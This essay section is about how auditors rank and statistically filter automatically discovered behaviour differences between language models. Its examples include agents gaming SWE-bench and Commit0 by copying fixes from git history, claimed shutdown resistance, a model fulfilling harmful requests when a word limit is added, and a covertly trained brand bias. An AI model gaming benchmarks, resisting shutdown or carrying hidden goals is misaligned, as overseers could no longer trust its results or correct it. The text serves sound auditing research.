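The simplest rule is to sort findings by severity, meaning how much harm each would indicate if true. This ranks Qwen's harmful advice above its brevity. But severity doesn't depend on the evidence, so an unsupported claim that the model resists being shut down would rank at least as high as the harmful advice.

A second rule multiplies a finding's severity by its credibility, the probability that it is true. The numbers in this table are invented, and so is the claim about shutdown, which has little evidence.

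| Finding | Severity, 1 to 5 | Credibility | Product | Severity, 1 to 100 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful advice | 5 | 0.95 | 4.75 | 100 | 95 |
| False information | 3 | 0.95 | 2.85 | 20 | 19 |
| Shorter answers | 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1 | 0.99 |
| Resists shutdown | 5 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 100 | 15 |

On the five-point scale, the claim about shutdown ranks below the finding about shorter answers. That seems wrong, because a 15% chance of such a serious problem deserves a few more tests. It ranks so low because the gravest finding on a five-point scale can count only five times as much as the most trivial one. On the wider scale, the claim about shutdown comes third, close behind the finding about false information. But if an auditor gave it a severity of 1,000, it would come first despite the poor evidence, so the scale needs as much thought as the ratings.

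Credibility is also hard to estimate. It depends on how plausible the claim was beforehand as well as on the evidence, so it isn't one minus the p-value (the chance of seeing evidence at least this strong if the models didn't differ). An auditor who has checked many findings by hand could estimate it as the share of similar claims with similar evidence that turned out to be true.

A third rule is to put stylistic findings in one list and possible safety findings in another. The auditor reads the top of both lists, so they don't have to compare style with safety, and stylistic findings can't push a finding about harmful behavior out of the top ten. This is probably the best default, since it requires only a rough classification and keeps the stylistic findings available.

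Some findings, such as fewer disclaimers or hedges, may or may not matter for safety. The auditor should put these in the safety list until somebody has read the answers. The auditor should also split any hypothesis that combines several differences before sorting it. For example, one of the Qwen hypotheses from the autoencoder concerns both pronouns and the promotion of aggressive growth strategies. A classifier that treated it as a remark about grammar would put the growth advice in the wrong list.

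### How sorting by severity promotes false alarms

Suppose a proposer writes 100 hypotheses. Ninety are about style, and 81 of those are true. Ten are about dangerous behaviour, and two of those are true. Overall, 83% of the hypotheses are correct, but if the auditor sorts them by severity, eight of the first ten are false.

These numbers are invented, but there are good reasons to expect the pattern. Most updates change the layout or length of a model's answers, while few make the model dangerous. Dangerous behaviour also tends to appear in few answers, so an apparent difference is more likely to be due to chance. For instance, Pope and colleagues' hypothesis that the unlearned Llama model resisted changes to its goals was rejected, but it would have been near the top of a list of untested hypotheses sorted by severity.

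Statisticians deal with the same problem when they test thousands of genes at once. They often control the false discovery rate, the expected share of accepted findings that are false. If an auditor accepts $R$ hypotheses and $V$ of them are false, this share, called the false discovery proportion, is $V/R$, or zero if $R$ is zero.

The standard method is a procedure that Benjamini and Hochberg introduced in 1995. The auditor calculates a p-value for each of $m$ hypotheses and sorts them from smallest to largest. The auditor then chooses a tolerable false discovery rate $\alpha$ and finds the largest rank $k$ for which

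$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,\alpha,$$

where $p_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th smallest p-value. The first $k$ hypotheses pass.

Here is an example with 20 hypotheses and a tolerable rate of 10%, so the limit rises by 0.005 with each rank. The first three rows use the Qwen results and the rest are invented. The p-values come from the coin calculation, and the 13 hypotheses not shown have larger p-values.

| Rank | Hypothesis about model B | Verdicts in favour | p-value | Limit |
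|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives shorter answers | 389 of 413 | below 0.000001 | 0.005 |
| 2 | Gives harmful advice | 17 of 17 | 0.000008 | 0.010 |
| 3 | Promotes aggressive growth strategies | 14 of 17 | 0.0064 | 0.015 |
| 4 | Uses fewer headings | 15 of 20 | 0.0207 | 0.020 |
| 5 | Asks fewer follow-up questions | 13 of 17 | 0.0245 | 0.025 |
| 6 | Tells users to hide debts from their family | 5 of 5 | 0.0313 | 0.030 |
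| 7 | Claims to be human | 4 of 4 | 0.0625 | 0.035 |

The largest rank that meets its limit is 5, so the first five hypotheses pass. The fourth passes even though it narrowly misses its own limit, because the procedure accepts every hypothesis ranked before the last one that meets its limit. The claim about debts fails. It would have passed the usual cutoff of 0.05, but among 20 false hypotheses, on average one falls below 0.05 by chance.

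The auditor can now sort the five remaining findings by severity. Harmful advice and growth strategies come first, and the claims about debts and being human go into a separate list for further tests. Those claims are worth keeping because all nine verdicts on them supported the hypothesis, and a few dozen prompts about debt could be enough to settle the first one.

The 10% applies to the whole accepted list, not to the part the auditor reads first. If 50 findings pass, about five may be false, and all five could be among the most alarming. Running the procedure on the safety hypotheses alone avoids this, provided the auditor separates them before seeing the results. Testing them separately can make the test stricter or more lenient. The claim about debts would pass if eight of the 20 hypotheses concerned safety, because its limit would be 0.0375, but it would fail if 12 did, because its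 limit would be 0.025.

### False discoveries in searches by language models

In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how often language models report behaviours that aren't there. They studied one target model at a time and gave the model searching for behaviours a specific question, such as which dishes the target writes a longer recipe for in French than in English, or in which situations it answers without hedging. They checked each reported behaviour by sending the target 100 new queries and running a statistical test.

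On the text tasks, the estimated false discovery rate was 93% when the searching method asked the target about its own behaviour, and 27% when an investigator agent chose its questions as it went and kept a research log. On the hedging task, both methods reported an average of 7.5 behaviours per run, but 6.2 of the agent's passed the check, compared with fewer than one from asking the target directly.

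They then added a statistical filter. It spends half of the queries on the search and the other half on testing what the search found. The original procedure's guarantee depends on how the tests are related, and findings about language models are often related in complicated ways, since a model that writes less will usually also give fewer caveats. Madras and colleagues therefore use e-values, for which larger numbers mean stronger evidence and which allow any relationship between the tests. They convert a p-value with the formula

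$$E = \kappa\, p^{\kappa - 1},$$

where $\kappa$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the researcher fixes in advance. A hypothesis passes if its rank is at most the largest $k$ for which $k E_{(k)}/m \ge 1/\alpha$.

With $\kappa = 0.5$, the finding about harmful advice in the example has an e-value of 181. At rank 2 of 20, this gives 2 × 181 / 20 = 18.1, which is above the required 10. The finding about growth strategies has an e-value of 6.3 and fails, as do all those after it. So this basic version accepts two findings, while the older procedure accepted five. Madras and colleagues mostly use a less strict version, but their filter still reduced the number of true discoveries by 36% on average. It also lowered the false discovery rate on the text tasks to 2% or less for every method. The filter worked less well on the image tasks, where one method still had a rate of 19%, above the 10% target.

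Part of the loss comes from having to state the maximum number of hypotheses beforehand. A researcher who allows for 50 but tests only 20 has to meet a standard 2.5 times as strict as necessary. Madras and colleagues' method, DISCO, uses the number actually tested. To keep the guarantee valid, its standard version shows the model that chooses the next hypothesis only a rough category of the evidence so far, and it stops testing a hypothesis once the evidence is strong enough or the hypothesis has had its share of queries. On the text tasks, DISCO made 7.1 true discoveries per run, compared with 4.4 for a similar method without this feature, and almost none of its findings were false.

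None of these tasks concerned harmful behaviour or a comparison of two models, so the rates may be different in an audit. The filter also gives every hypothesis the same weight. A related version allows unequal weights if the researcher sets them in advance, so an auditor could in principle make it easier for serious claims to pass, though this would make it harder for the rest. Like the coin calculation, the filter can't correct a judge that makes the same mistake every time, and more data would only make the false finding look more certain.

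### Leaving the decision to people

Some tools find unusual behaviour automatically and leave a person to decide what matters. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) describes one for AI agents, which carry out tasks by running commands and editing files. (A different Zhong developed the propose-and-verify method.) Hodoscope has a language model summarise each action in general terms and places similar summaries close together on a map. It then highlights regions where one group of agents is much more active than the others. A reviewer clicks on the highlighted points and reads the actions behind them.

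The summaries remove file and library names, which would otherwise make actions cluster by software project. This is similar to removing style from a pair of answers. In one of the three tests, the first confirmed problem came third in the review order with the summaries and 31st without them.

That test involved SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents fix known software faults. Some agents could look up the official fix in the project's history with the command "git log". When Zhong and colleagues showed such an action to Claude Opus 4.6, it described the command as "a routine investigation step". It identified the problem only after they gave it a report describing the exploit. A newer model might do better, but the example shows that a language model may give a low severity rating to a kind of misbehaviour that nobody has described to it, which would put the finding at the bottom of the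 list.

The exploit accounted for only 79 of the 4,006 actions (2.0%) by the agent under review, but it was easy to see on the map because those actions were concentrated in one place and the other agents rarely did the same. On a second benchmark, Commit0, the tool led to the discovery of a previously unknown flaw that also let agents copy answers from a project's history. After the maintainers fixed it, the model MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%.

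Hodoscope can also suggest an order for reading actions. It starts with one from the most distinctive region, then repeatedly picks the remaining action with the highest product of distinctiveness and distance from the nearest action already chosen. This keeps a reviewer from seeing 20 examples of the same habit in a row. An auditor could order findings about two models in the same way, so that "more concise" drops down the list once "gives shorter answers" is on it. Zhong and colleagues estimate that, compared with random sampling, this order reduced the number of actions a person had to read before the first confirmed problem by a factor of 6 to 23. Ordering by variety alone didn't help, and on two of the three benchmarks it did worse than random sampling.

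Very rare misbehaviour, such as an action seen in a single run, may not form a visible group. A distinctive group can also be harmless, since two agents may prefer different ways of finding a bug. Reviewers therefore need to know enough about the task to tell a shortcut from an exploit. Each review in these tests took under ten minutes, but the researchers did the reviews themselves.

Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, used a model's internal states to find groups of changes. They compared two versions of the open model OLMo 2, from before and after training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. For each of several hundred user prompts, they fed both versions' answers to the earlier model and calculated the difference between its average internal states. They did the same for the preferred and rejected answers in a sample of the training data. Then they grouped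 the prompts and training examples by how similar these differences were.

One group contained answers in which the later model put titles in bold, and another contained longer replies to greetings such as "Hi". A third contained harmful requests that the earlier model refused and the later one fulfilled. The groups appeared side by side, and their similarity scores did not show that the third was more important. Xiao and Aranguri chose to study it partly because it was relevant to safety.

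Ranking the findings by safety relevance revealed that the later model sometimes fulfilled a harmful request if the user added an innocent instruction about format, such as a limit of 50 words. Across 120 such prompts, 7.6% of its answers were harmful, although it nearly always refused the same requests without the extra instruction. Removing the 30,000 training pairs (out of about 378,000) most closely associated with the behaviour reduced the rate to 2.9%. A person who dismissed every group that involved formatting could have missed this dangerous one.

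Xiao and Aranguri leave automatically identifying the worrying groups to future work. A person can easily identify them when there are only a few groups to read, but hundreds of hypotheses require some automatic ranking, which may be best used to decide which ones a person reads first. Their method also requires access to the model's internals and training data, which an outside auditor seldom has.

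### Small harms that are common

A common problem can do more harm in total than a rare and serious one. Suppose the fine-tuned Qwen model replaced the original and answered a million prompts like those in the test. If the judge's verdicts are right, it would give harmful advice in about 34,000 cases where the original wouldn't, and it would invent information in about 166,000 more cases than the original. The harmful advice would do more damage in total only if each case were, on average, about five times as bad as a case of invented information.

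This is a good reason to keep frequency in the calculation. The expected harm from a finding is roughly

$$\text{credibility} \times \text{combined score} \times \text{harm per case},$$

and an auditor who sorts by this would give both kinds of problem their due. Even length could come first, since the combined score for shorter answers is 21 times the score for harmful advice. But that would require a shorter answer to do at least a twenty-first as much harm as dangerous advice, and many shorter answers do no harm at all.

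Expected harm is less suitable when a single case could be catastrophic or irreversible, because a small error in the estimated frequency then greatly changes the result. The frequency also depends on who uses the model. Someone who mostly asks about money might encounter the bad advice much more often than the 3.4% measured on general conversations. Calculating expected harm separately for each group of prompts is therefore useful, for the same reason that proposing hypotheses within each group is.

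### Serious causes with harmless signs

Severity ratings can also mislead when a dangerous change appears only in trivial behaviour. If someone secretly trained a model to favour one company, the only visible sign in ordinary conversations might be that it recommends the company's saucepans in recipes a little more often. A rater who reads "mentions one brand of saucepan more often" would give it the lowest severity, although it is the best clue available. The change in tone that testers noticed in the withdrawn GPT-4o update was a real example of such a clue.

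Some indirect evidence suggests that people are poor at recognising such clues. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* describes a search for training sets that look ordinary but cause unwanted behaviour, such as threatening users or resisting shutdown. Machine-learning researchers read 64 of these training sets and guessed what each would cause. They were right in 63% of trials, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

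A frontier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was right in 86% of trials on the same sets. But it named the behaviour that the set was designed to produce in only 57% of trials, and most of its other correct answers were "resisting shutdown", which two thirds of the sets happened to cause. The study was also about training data rather than a model's answers, and side effects rather than hidden goals, so it suggests only that the link between something that looks harmless and something dangerous can be hard to see.

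An auditor can't investigate every small difference as if it hid a serious problem. It is more practical to ask the developer which of the stylistic differences the training was meant to produce. Shorter answers may have been intended, but a preference for one brand of saucepan almost certainly wasn't. The auditor can then follow up the unexplained differences by asking the models higher-stakes questions, such as whether to buy shares in the saucepan maker or how serious its latest safety recall is.
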